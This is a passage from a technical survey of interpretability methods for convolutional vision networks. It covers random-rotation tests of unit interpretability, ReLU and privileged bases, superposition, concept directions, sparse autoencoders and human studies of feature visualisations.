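1. They filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and adjusted its rows until each had length 1 and all were perpendicular. The result is a random rotation Q.
2. They multiplied the 256 activations at every position by Q, which produced 256 new maps for each picture.
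3. They scored these maps with Network Dissection as if each came from a unit, and counted the distinct concepts that had a detector.

An arbitrary random matrix might shrink some directions almost to zero, so a fall in the count could be due to lost information, but a rotation rules this out.

The rotated representation had 80% fewer distinct detectors than the original. If almost any direction matched a concept, the rotated axes would have matched about as many concepts as the units did, though different ones. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the number of distinct detectors fell in both. It fell further for Places365, which they attribute to that network having more detectors before rotation.

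Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the units unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation. If Q turns two axes by 90 degrees, for example, Q^0.5 turns them by 45 degrees. The number of detectors fell as α increased.

An axis can respond to several concepts and still pass the 0.04 cut-off. Suppose several objects each cover 1% of the pixels, and an axis's mask, which covers 0.5%, is split evenly among some of them. The IoU is 0.5 if the mask lies in one object and 0.2 if it is split between two. It falls below the cut-off only when the mask is split among nine or more. A loss of 80% therefore suggests that most of the rotated axes were far from any labelled concept, rather than slightly worse versions of the original detectors.

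### Why random directions can look meaningful

Szegedy and colleagues judged directions by their top pictures, which is a lenient test and can mislead. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the best axis for heads after the rotation had top pictures that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole of Broden was lower than that of the best head unit. For most of the concepts they illustrate, the single unit had both more consistent top pictures and a higher IoU.

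A likely reason is that the pictures with the highest values along any direction have similar activations in some respect, so a person looking at a few of them can usually find something they share.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating pictures that activate parts of a network, reports that random directions in GoogLeNet often seem interpretable, but less often than units do, which fits both findings. This is a general impression without a count, and the article's illustrations of random directions were chosen by hand. Still, it suggests that the advantage of units is not due only to Broden's vocabulary. The two hypotheses also conflict less than they seem to, since random directions can be partly interpretable and units more so.

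### Retraining after a rotation

Rotating the representation x to r = Qx does not change the network's accuracy if the next step rotates it back, because g(Qᵀr) = g(x), where g is the rest of the network. This does not show whether ordinary training could learn to use the rotated axes.

Zhou and colleagues checked this with an AlexNet trained on Places365. They froze everything up to pool5, the pooling layer after conv5, and replaced the three fully connected layers above it with untrained ones. They trained these new layers twice, once on the original pool5 activations and once on randomly rotated ones.

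| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% |
| Upper layers retrained, no rotation | 51.9% |
| Upper layers retrained, full rotation | 51.7% |

Retraining improved accuracy in both cases, and the rotation lowered it by at most 0.2 percentage points. The retraining used a rotation of pool5, whereas the detector counts came from conv5. Rotating one is not quite equivalent to rotating the other, because taking the largest value in each neighbourhood and then rotating gives different numbers from rotating first. But the algebraic argument applies directly to conv5, since an added layer could undo the rotation before pooling.

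Two networks can have the same accuracy but very different numbers of concept detectors, so accuracy does not determine how interpretable the units are. Bau and colleagues conclude that discriminative power neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it. However, ordinary training does not randomly rotate a network's representation, so accuracy and interpretability could still be correlated in practice.

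### Rotating before the non-linearity

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, seem to find the opposite. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, multiplied the first layer's outputs by a random rotation, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones. They then rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the rest, and continued through the network. Accuracy fell considerably, and more so for later layers. The errors were about as large as if the frozen layers had kept their initial random weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also reduced accuracy substantially.

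The difference is where each study applied the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated each layer's weighted sums before ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums with zero. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations after ReLU, just before the first fully connected layer. That layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can absorb the rotation into its weights.

To see what goes wrong, suppose the dog and wheel units have values of (4, −4) for a dog and (−2, −2) for a blank wall before ReLU, and the rotation is again 45 degrees.

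| Operation | Dog | Blank wall |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU only | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| ReLU, then rotation | (2.83, −2.83) | (0, 0) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When the rotation comes after ReLU, the dog and the wall still have different values, and the next layer can recover the originals. When the rotation comes before ReLU, the dog's values become (0, −5.66) and the wall's become (−2.83, 0). ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so later layers can't tell them apart even if they are retrained. A real layer has many more units and would rarely lose all information about the dog, but ReLU would still cut off different combinations of values from the ones it cut off during training.

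Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which changes a later layer can undo. For a change A to the values before ReLU, there must be some matrix B such that

ReLU(Ax) = B · ReLU(x)

for every x. They prove that this holds only when A reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare representations, gives the same result. A 45-degree rotation does not qualify.

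Godfrey and colleagues also tested the prediction on a version of the same small network that had about 87% accuracy. They changed one layer before ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than random rotation did. Freezing and retraining were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

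The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Accuracy does not depend on the basis when the next operation is linear, but it does where ReLU acts, because ReLU is applied to each unit separately. More than one basis can work, since Brown and colleagues also found that separately trained networks arrive at different ones. A rotation before ReLU would damage a network even if nobody could understand its units, so the damage does not show that the units are interpretable.

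### Whether ReLU makes units interpretable

ReLU is one reason concepts might line up with units. If a unit responds only to dogs, ReLU can suppress weak evidence of a dog without affecting anything else. If a unit mixes dogs with wheels, ReLU applies its cut-off to their combined value, so evidence for one can cancel evidence against the other. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* notes that researchers have informally attributed interpretable units to operations that act on each unit separately, and offers a more formal argument for this explanation.

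Godfrey and colleagues tested the idea by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. They measured the fraction of axes that matched a concept rather than the number of distinct concepts.

- In an ordinary ResNet-50, the fraction fell as the rotation increased, as it had in AlexNet.
- In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each group of layers, it stayed about the same.
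- In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no such operation at that point, it rose.

The modified ResNet-50 is the most informative of these because it differs from the ordinary one mainly in lacking the final ReLU, whereas ConvNeXt differs in many other ways. The modified network still classified well, with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer concept detectors before any rotation, so rotation had fewer to remove. This would be expected if ReLU were responsible for aligning concepts with units, but it also means that the layers showing no drop had units that were not very interpretable to start with.

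The proof about ReLU shows that the units are a special basis for the network's computation, but not that training will make individual units represent concepts. Godfrey and colleagues present the link to interpretability as speculation and acknowledge that their theory leaves out effects of the training procedure, such as penalties on large weights. Their experiment shows that the advantage of units over random directions depends on the architecture, so it is risky to assume this advantage for a layer that nobody has tested, particularly one without a ReLU.

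### Batch normalisation

A network can also have fewer concept detectors without being less accurate. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's values over a small batch of training pictures, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Zhou and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. The network was slightly more accurate than the version without it (50.5% compared with about 50.0%), but had far fewer concept detectors in conv5. The count varied little between repeated training runs, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

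They suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which would make it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training, with an effect similar to that of a random rotation. They call this an intuition and did not test it. Full whitening removes the correlations between units and equalises their scales. The activations then vary equally in every direction, so their variances and correlations no longer favour one basis over another. But batch normalisation only rescales each unit separately. According to the analysis by Godfrey and colleagues, this adds freedom to rescale individual units but not to rotate them. The ReLU that follows also acts on one unit at a time.

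One could test the conjecture by searching the batch-normalised network for directions that match the missing concepts. Such directions should exist if training only rotated the axes. If the search finds none, the network may no longer represent those concepts along single directions.

It is also unclear how far the result generalises. ResNet-152, which ranked first among the architectures, uses batch normalisation throughout, so a network can have both batch normalisation and many concept detectors. This does not show that batch normalisation is harmless, because ResNet-152's width may account for its high count.

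### Better than random directions, but not necessarily the best

A random rotation is a weak baseline because its directions are chosen with no knowledge of the network. Units that match concepts better than these directions may not match them better than carefully chosen ones. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) treats the choice of a basis as a practical step in explaining a layer, with the units as only one option.

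Random sampling would almost certainly miss a better direction if there were one. In a space with 256 axes, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/16. Coming within 45 degrees of the given direction requires a cosine of at least 0.71, more than eleven standard deviations above the average. Suppose a layer represented dogs by two units in equal parts. The ideal direction would lie 45 degrees from each unit, and a few hundred random directions would have practically no chance of coming that close to it. The units would score higher than the random directions, even though neither unit was the best description of how the layer represents dogs.

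Some units respond to several things that a person would want to separate. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies.

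## Finding directions when one unit responds to several things

A unit that responds to both cats and cars is not well described by either label. The standard example of such a polysemantic unit comes from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain through the connections between its units in *Zoom In* (2020). According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, the unit is active for a cat's face, a cat's legs or the front of a car, and nobody has found a shared feature that would explain this. A strong connection from this unit to one in the next layer could carry evidence of cats, cars or both, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, says that polysemantic units limited this kind of analysis in the later layers.

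### Three features in two units

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two units represents cats, cars and grass. Two units allow only two perpendicular directions, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart, such as (0.87, 0.5) for cats, (−0.87, 0.5) for cars and (0, −1) for grass. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adds the products.

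| Position shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat score | Car score | Grass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| grass | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| a cat and a car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 has the same value for a cat as for a car, so it is polysemantic. The network still loses no information when only one feature is present, because the other two scores are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, and a ReLU sets them to zero. The unwanted contribution of one feature to another's score is called interference, and it causes errors when features occur together. A cat and a car at the same position each get half their proper score, and all three features together give the same scores as none.

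Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are rare. If each of the three features is present at 1% of positions, independently of the others, only about 1% of the positions with any feature have more than one. If each is present at half of all positions, the figure is 57%.

Larger layers have much more room for features. Random directions in a layer with 256 units have cosines of only about 1/16, so the layer could hold far more than 256 features with little interference between any two of them. But the interference adds up when several features are active at once. If 16 are active, the error in any other feature's score is typically around 0.25. Some researchers suspect that interference also helps to explain adversarial examples.

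The example uses activations from before a ReLU because activations after it can't be negative. Two vectors of non-negative activations are never more than 90 degrees apart, so interference between them can only add to a score. The next layer has to subtract a constant to remove that interference.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. The 45-degree rotation of the dog and wheel units also produced an axis that responds equally to both, even though there were only as many features as axes and no interference. With or without superposition, the remedy is to look for better directions than the units. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in whether the experimenter already knows which concept to look for.

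### Fitting a direction to a labelled concept

If the concept is known and somebody has labelled it, the simplest approach is to learn a weight for every unit so that the weighted sum picks out the concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for the concepts in Broden. They turned each unit on or off at every position, using the same threshold as Network Dissection. A position belongs to the predicted region if

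Σ w_k · [a_k > T_k] > 0

where the bracket is 1 if unit k exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8 for three units, a position that activates the first two has a sum of 1.1 and counts as part of the concept. One that activates the first and third has −0.2 and doesn't. Training adjusted the weights separately for each of the 682 concepts with outlines. For 1,189 concepts, including scenes and textures, Fong and Vedaldi also fitted weights that only had to decide whether a picture contained the concept, using each unit's average activation over the picture.

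They compared these combinations with the best single unit for each concept, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. A combination includes the single unit as a special case, so it could hardly do worse on the training pictures. They therefore scored both on held-out pictures. At outlining concepts, the combination did at least as well as the single unit for 91.6% of concepts in conv1, and this share fell steadily to 75.7% in conv5. At recognising whether a picture contained the concept, it did at least as well for 85% to 90% of concepts in every layer.

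The outlining test favours combinations because they can cover more of the image, which has little to do with superposition. A single unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels, which limits its IoU for anything large, while the joined masks of 128 units could cover up to 64%. This probably explains part of the result for colours, where combinations scored up to four times as high as single units and conv5 needed 128 units to reach its best score. Objects needed 16 units, and parts and materials only eight. The recognition test is better evidence because it uses the units' full activations. In that test, accuracy levelled off at about 50 units for most kinds of concept and about 15 for scenes.

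When combinations of units did worse than single units, the cause was usually too few training examples. In conv5, combinations were worse at recognizing 133 concepts, and 103 of those had at most 20 training pictures, so the weights overfitted to incidental details of those pictures. Very small objects also caused problems in the outlining test.

These results show that several units together carry more information about most concepts than any single unit does, but not that the network itself stores each concept along the fitted direction. For example, a classifier could recognise dogs by adding up the outputs of a fur unit, a muzzle unit and an ear unit that each respond to one thing. It would need several units even without superposition.

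Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 as a way to find a concept's direction using only pictures with and without the concept. The experimenter trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for the two sets of pictures, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's direction. The method then measures how much a class score changes with a small step in that direction. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) object that this sensitivity doesn't establish whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

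They also avoid collecting pictures of the concept. For a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19, they wrote captions that mention the concept, ran them through CLIP's text encoder and averaged the results. A linear map, fitted on ordinary training pictures, translates between CLIP's representation and the network's. However, this method produces a direction for any phrase, even if the network can't distinguish what the phrase describes. With a direction fitted to labelled pictures, one could detect this failure because accuracy on held-out pictures would be near chance.

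Fitting a direction is the right way to answer a specific question, such as whether a layer distinguishes striped animals from plain ones, but it can't find features that researchers didn't think to test for.

### Factorising the activations for one class

Suppose instead that someone wants to know what a network picks up in pictures of one class, such as trucks, and has no list of concepts. CRAFT, a method from 2023, collects the activations for pictures of the class in a matrix A, with one row per picture or image patch and one column per unit. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

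A ≈ ZD, with no negative entries in Z or D

Each row of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the amount of each direction in one patch. Suppose three patches have activations of (3, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 3) on two units. If the directions are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the first patch matches the first direction, the second patch matches the second, and the third is the sum of the two. If the first patch shows a wheel and the second a windscreen, the third may well show both. Because no entry in D or Z can be negative, directions add up like the parts of an object and can't cancel each other out.

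This method needs a few hundred pictures and very little computing. However, the directions describe only the pictures used to build the matrix, so another class would need a new factorisation.

*Local vs distributed representations* (2024), an earlier study led by Colin, used CRAFT to test whether such directions are easier for people to understand than units. The researchers started with 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most, factorised their activations, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did Borowski and colleagues' task. They were shown nine pictures that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that hardly activated it, and used these as a guide to choose between two new pictures. Each person saw only units or only directions. The table gives the percentage of correct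 answers from the March 2026 revision, which analyses about 130 participants per experiment.

| Experiment | Units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments try to block a shortcut. If all the strongly activating pictures show fish and all the others show monkeys, a participant can choose the picture without a monkey and learn nothing about the feature. To match the pictures more closely, the researchers chose weakly activating ones from the same or related classes. The shortcut does help people. In the 2026 study, when Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of each unit's range, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50, where chance is 50%. But the shortcut probably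 doesn't explain the advantage of directions, because that advantage grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points on ResNet-50 after the matching. The researchers say the matching worked only partly.

Directions from deeper layers were easier to understand than those from earlier ones (a correlation with depth of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16). Units showed no significant trend with depth. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG-16 when people saw directions, but not when they saw units. Its directions were also spread over more units, which is consistent with more superposition. If so, judging ResNet-50 by its units would understate how interpretable it is.

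At least some of the advantage has a simpler explanation. The factorisation sorts one unit's top pictures into themes, and the test uses the most common theme. Almost any reasonable way of sorting 300 pictures by their activations would give a more uniform set than the unsorted pictures, whether or not the network represents the theme as one feature. Comparing against groups from an ordinary clustering method would have shown how much the particular directions matter. The study covers only directions found within a single unit's top pictures, leaving dictionaries for whole layers to future work.

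### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for finding directions in a whole layer. It is a small network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a large set of learned directions, the dictionary, using only a few at a time. In the version that Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied to a convolutional network, an encoder turns the activations x at one position into amounts z, and a decoder adds up the directions in those amounts:

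z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the amounts:

L = mean (x̂ − x)² + λ · mean |z|

With λ = 0, the autoencoder could use thousands of directions at every position, and there would be no reason for any of them to have a clear meaning. A larger λ leaves fewer directions active, but it makes the reconstruction worse and shrinks the remaining amounts. For example, if the right amount is 1 and the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, the loss is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2. The TopK version has no penalty, which avoids this shrinkage. It keeps the K largest amounts and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active directions directly.

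*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used the penalty, while Bozoukov used TopK on later layers of the same network. Their settings differ a good deal from Sharma's.

| Study | Layers | Directions per unit | Sparsity | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | five early layers of InceptionV1 | 2 to 8 | λ from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 billion activation vectors |
| Bozoukov | mixed4a to mixed4e of InceptionV1 | 16 | K = 32 | about 1 billion per autoencoder |
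| Sharma | last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny | 10.7 | λ = 10⁻² | about 392,000, used 100 times |

The values of λ are not comparable because their effect depends on the scale of the activations and on whether the loss adds or averages its terms. K is easier to interpret. Layer mixed4b has 512 units, so Bozoukov's dictionary has 8,192 directions, and at most 32 of them (0.4%) are active at any position.

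Most positions in a picture show background and produce small activations. To save computing time, Gorton sampled ten positions per picture, favouring those with large activations, and Bozoukov took the ten largest. Their dictionaries may therefore represent weak activations poorly.

Gorton's clearest result concerns curve detectors, units in layer mixed3b that respond to curves of a particular orientation. Earlier researchers had found units for many orientations, with gaps in between. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii, and found directions that matched the known units and others that filled several of the gaps. This is better evidence than the pictures that most strongly activate a direction, because the artificial curves vary one property at a time and the missing orientations could be predicted in advance.

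The autoencoders also split some units into several directions. One unit in the layer conv2d1, which earlier researchers had been unable to classify, contributes to directions for brightness gradients at various angles, for colour contrast and for complex striped patterns. Another, in mixed3b, responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split into one direction for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake of the autoencoder and trained two more with a larger λ. As λ increased, the direction that responded to both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features found in a layer depend partly on the experimenter's choice of λ.

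In the later layers, Bozoukov found directions for animals facing left or right, for animals in one part of the picture, and for particular dog breeds. Both studies present selected examples, so neither shows what share of a dictionary's directions are as clear as its examples. Gorton says the paper doesn't try to establish the pattern systematically.

That share matters because an autoencoder can rebuild a layer almost perfectly even when some of its directions still respond to several things, as Sharma's study indicates. The study's network distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder learned 8,192 directions for the 768 units in the network's last stage, and its reconstruction accounted for 99.78% of the variance in the activations on test pictures. Sharma inspected 100 strongly active directions and chose eight clear ones for further tests, but several of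 the eight still mixed different things. One responded mainly to the fairings under the wings but also to various parts of the fuselage. Another responded to the rear landing gear and sometimes the engines, and only on the Boeing 737.

Sparse autoencoders are worth using when the aim is to list a layer's features without deciding beforehand what they are, but they need far more data than the other methods, and somebody has to interpret thousands of directions afterwards. They are also best trained on all the units of a layer together. Gorton first trained them on one of InceptionV1's parallel branches at a time to save computation. Later autoencoders for all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch with 5 × 5 filters. An autoencoder trained on one branch misses part of such features.

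### When a dictionary can't be trusted

Different sets of directions can describe the same activations equally accurately. The three patches with activations (3, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 3) can be reconstructed with zero error from the directions (3, 1) and (1, 2), or from the two units, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Sparsity is the only reason to prefer the first pair, which needs four non-zero amounts instead of six, and in a real layer many dictionaries may be about equally sparse.

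Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, warn that sparse autoencoders are unstable in practice for this reason. Small changes to the sparsity, dictionary size, random starting weights or training schedule can produce very different directions with similar reconstruction error, so the error can't be used to detect the problem. An experimenter can detect it by training the autoencoder twice on the same activations with different random seeds, matching each direction to the closest one from the other run, and check­ing the cosine similarity of each pair. A direction with no close match is more likely to reflect the seed than the network. This test doesn't show whether a second network has the same directions.

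Archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for large vision models, makes the dictionary more stable by limiting where directions can lie. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This prevents training from placing a direction in a region where the network never has any activations. Stable directions can still be hard to understand.

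Dead directions are easier to spot because few or no pictures activate them. They waste part of the dictionary, and the features they might have described stay mixed together in other directions. Bozoukov cites a language-model autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million directions were alive. To reduce the problem, Bozoukov used TopK and made the decoder's matrix the transpose of the encoder's, but does not report how many dead directions remained.

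A direction that is active nearly everywhere isn't useful either, because it can't distinguish one picture from another. It may represent the average activation, which Sharma subtracted before training so that the dictionary would describe only departures from it. In their study of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues excluded directions active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per model. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because a direction for sky or grass could exceed it and still be clear.

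Automatic scores don't reliably detect any of this. Rocchi and colleagues point out that even dictionaries of random directions may get interpretability scores similar to those of trained ones. A high score therefore means little unless the experimenter has also scored a random dictionary of the same size on the same layer. Bau and colleagues made a similar comparison between units and randomly rotated axes.

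Rocchi and colleagues suggest checking a dictionary against labelled concepts as well. They take concept directions from a concept bottleneck model, a network that has to predict named concepts before it predicts a class. For each concept direction v, they look for a few dictionary directions d_i that add up to it:

v ≈ Σ α_i · d_i, with no negative α_i

If the layer represents "striped" and the dictionary is good, a few of the dictionary's directions should be enough to rebuild that concept. Most of the directions needn't match any label, since the dictionary was trained to find features that nobody had listed. But if none of the expected concepts can be rebuilt from a few directions, there is reason to doubt the unfamiliar directions too.

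## Showing features to people and testing what they understand

Rebuilding labelled concepts from a dictionary tests the dictionary's directions only indirectly. A more direct test is to show people what a unit or direction responds to and ask them to predict its response to new pictures. Their accuracy depends partly on how the feature is presented, and experimenters usually present it in one of two ways.

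### Natural and synthesised pictures

The simpler way to show people a feature is to use photographs. The experimenter runs a dataset of photographs through the network, averages the unit's activation map for each one, and keeps those with the highest averages. However, a photograph usually contains more than the unit responds to. If the top nine all show fish in blue water, the experimenter can't tell from them whether the unit responds to fish, scales or the color blue.

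The alternative is a feature visualisation, a picture that a program synthesises for the unit. The program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel value would affect the unit's average activation, changes all the pixels in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times. This is gradient ascent. If a_k(x) is the average activation of unit k for picture x, the program looks for

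x* = arg max [ mean over t of a_k(t(x)) − λ · R(x) ]

where t stands for small random shifts and rotations of the picture. The regulariser R is a penalty on unnatural-looking pictures, for example those in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets its weight.

Without these restrictions, the result usually looks like noise. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a unit adds them up with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 in no visible pattern. Changing every value by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, then raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15, although the change is too faint to see. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that plain gradient ascent produces such adversarial patterns and that random shifts and rotations counteract them. Shifting noise by one pixel misaligns its values with the weights, but a unit for eyes still responds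 to an eye after the same shift.

The regulariser also brings in the experimenter's assumptions about what pictures look like, so some of what people see may come from it rather than from the unit. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, find fault with both kinds of picture. Synthesised ones can drift away from anything natural. Photographs above a cut-off tend to lie only just above it, so a slightly different cut-off can change the selection and the apparent meaning of the feature. They propose sampling pictures from a distribution between the two:

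q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of picture x among natural images and s(x) is the feature's activation. With β = 1, a picture with an activation of 5 gets a boost e² ≈ 7.4 times as large as one with an activation of 3. A larger β gives stronger activations but less typical pictures. They drew the samples with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and tested the method on DINOv3, a vision transformer.

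### Choosing between two pictures

Borowski and colleagues used their forced-choice task to test whether people learn more from photographs or from synthesised pictures. In the main condition, the nine strongest and nine weakest reference pictures for a unit of InceptionV1 were either all photographs or all synthesised. The two queries, the new pictures people chose between, were always photographs.

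The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and 45 units. The second had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and 80 units.

| Reference pictures | Synthesised | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

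Without reference pictures, people's accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%. Synthesised pictures therefore help, but photographs help more. In the first experiment, people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than beginners. Units that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a poor selection of units.

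One objection is that the comparison favours photographs because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but people can match fish with fish without knowing which part of the fish matters, and the test counts their answer as correct even if they are wrong about what activates the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine networks. They tested 84 units from each, with 30 people per unit, and collected more than 130,000 answers. Photographs again helped people more than synthesised pictures in every network where they compared the two. The units that people understood well from photographs were often not the ones they understood well from synthesised pictures, so a unit's score depends partly on which kind of picture people are shown.

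The scores also depend on how extreme the queries are. Borowski and colleagues took the strongly activating query from the top 110 of 50,000 photographs and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20, to measure the best performance people could reach. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme queries, people did much worse. People could therefore score 92% while understanding only a unit's strongest responses. Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold has the same limitation.

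### When synthesised pictures mislead

Synthesised pictures may help less than photographs because the network processes them differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Don't trust your eyes*, using the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit is known to stand for one class. They synthesised a picture for each class and compared its activations in every earlier layer with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes.

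Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised pictures had a similarity score of roughly 0. In these layers, the activations from a picture made for the cat unit were no closer to those from a cat photograph than the activations from a pizza photograph were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a good picture of a cat doesn't need the fine texture of a photograph. But the mismatch extends to layers that respond to parts of objects, where a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should produce activations similar to those from a cat photograph. The check covers only last-layer units, so the mismatch may be larger or smaller for units in the middle of a network.

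Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that a synthesised picture shows at best where a unit's activation is highest, and that we can infer little about a function's other values from its highest point. For example, two units could both reach their maximum activation of 10 on the same picture of a fish and their minimum of 0 on the same blank wall, while the first has an activation of 9 for most other fish and the second an activation of 1. Their visualisations would be identical, although only the first unit is a fish detector.

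Geirhos and colleagues prove that reading the pictures more cleverly can't remove this ambiguity. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, and those two values, can guarantee a correct answer even about whether a new picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such a guarantee is possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. They also built networks that classified photographs almost normally but whose visualisations showed whatever the researchers chose.

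The proof concerns what is possible for some function. Synthesised pictures are evidently more informative about units from ordinary training than in the worst case, since people who saw them chose correctly 82% of the time. The proof's reasoning also applies to top photographs, since they too show only high activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always together with other methods. A tester can follow this advice by checking a proposed meaning on pictures from the whole range of a unit's activations.

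### Scoring above chance without understanding the feature

People can also succeed in the forced-choice task by elimination, ruling out the query that resembles the weakest reference pictures. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said the weakest pictures were important to their decisions.

In their control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the pictures that activated each unit most strongly with pictures from the middle of its range. People scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 answers) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants, 1,840 answers). Zimmermann and colleagues had already tested both networks with the normal reference pictures.

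| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reference pictures | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative strongest pictures | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 has the higher raw score, but ViT-B/32 is ahead after subtracting each network's baseline. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores can't be compared between architectures. The reversed order is also uncertain, because it depends on the method of correction. A network with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Dividing each difference by that maximum, as in the last row, makes the two networks nearly equal. The baselines also have a margin of error of about two points each. The control experiment is therefore a good reason to ignore a three-point gap, but only weak evidence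 that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that people can't answer by ruling out a second picture. They tested six vision transformers, using directions from sparse autoencoders as the features, but the tasks would work equally well for units of a convolutional network. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

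In both tasks, people see a synthesised picture, the nine photographs that activate the feature most, and heatmaps of where the feature is active in each photograph. A method called RISE makes the heatmaps by hiding random parts of a photograph and recording how the activation changes. In the first task, people see a new photograph and click where they expect the feature to be active.

The score depends on the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of its pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with values no higher than the heatmap's mean. Then

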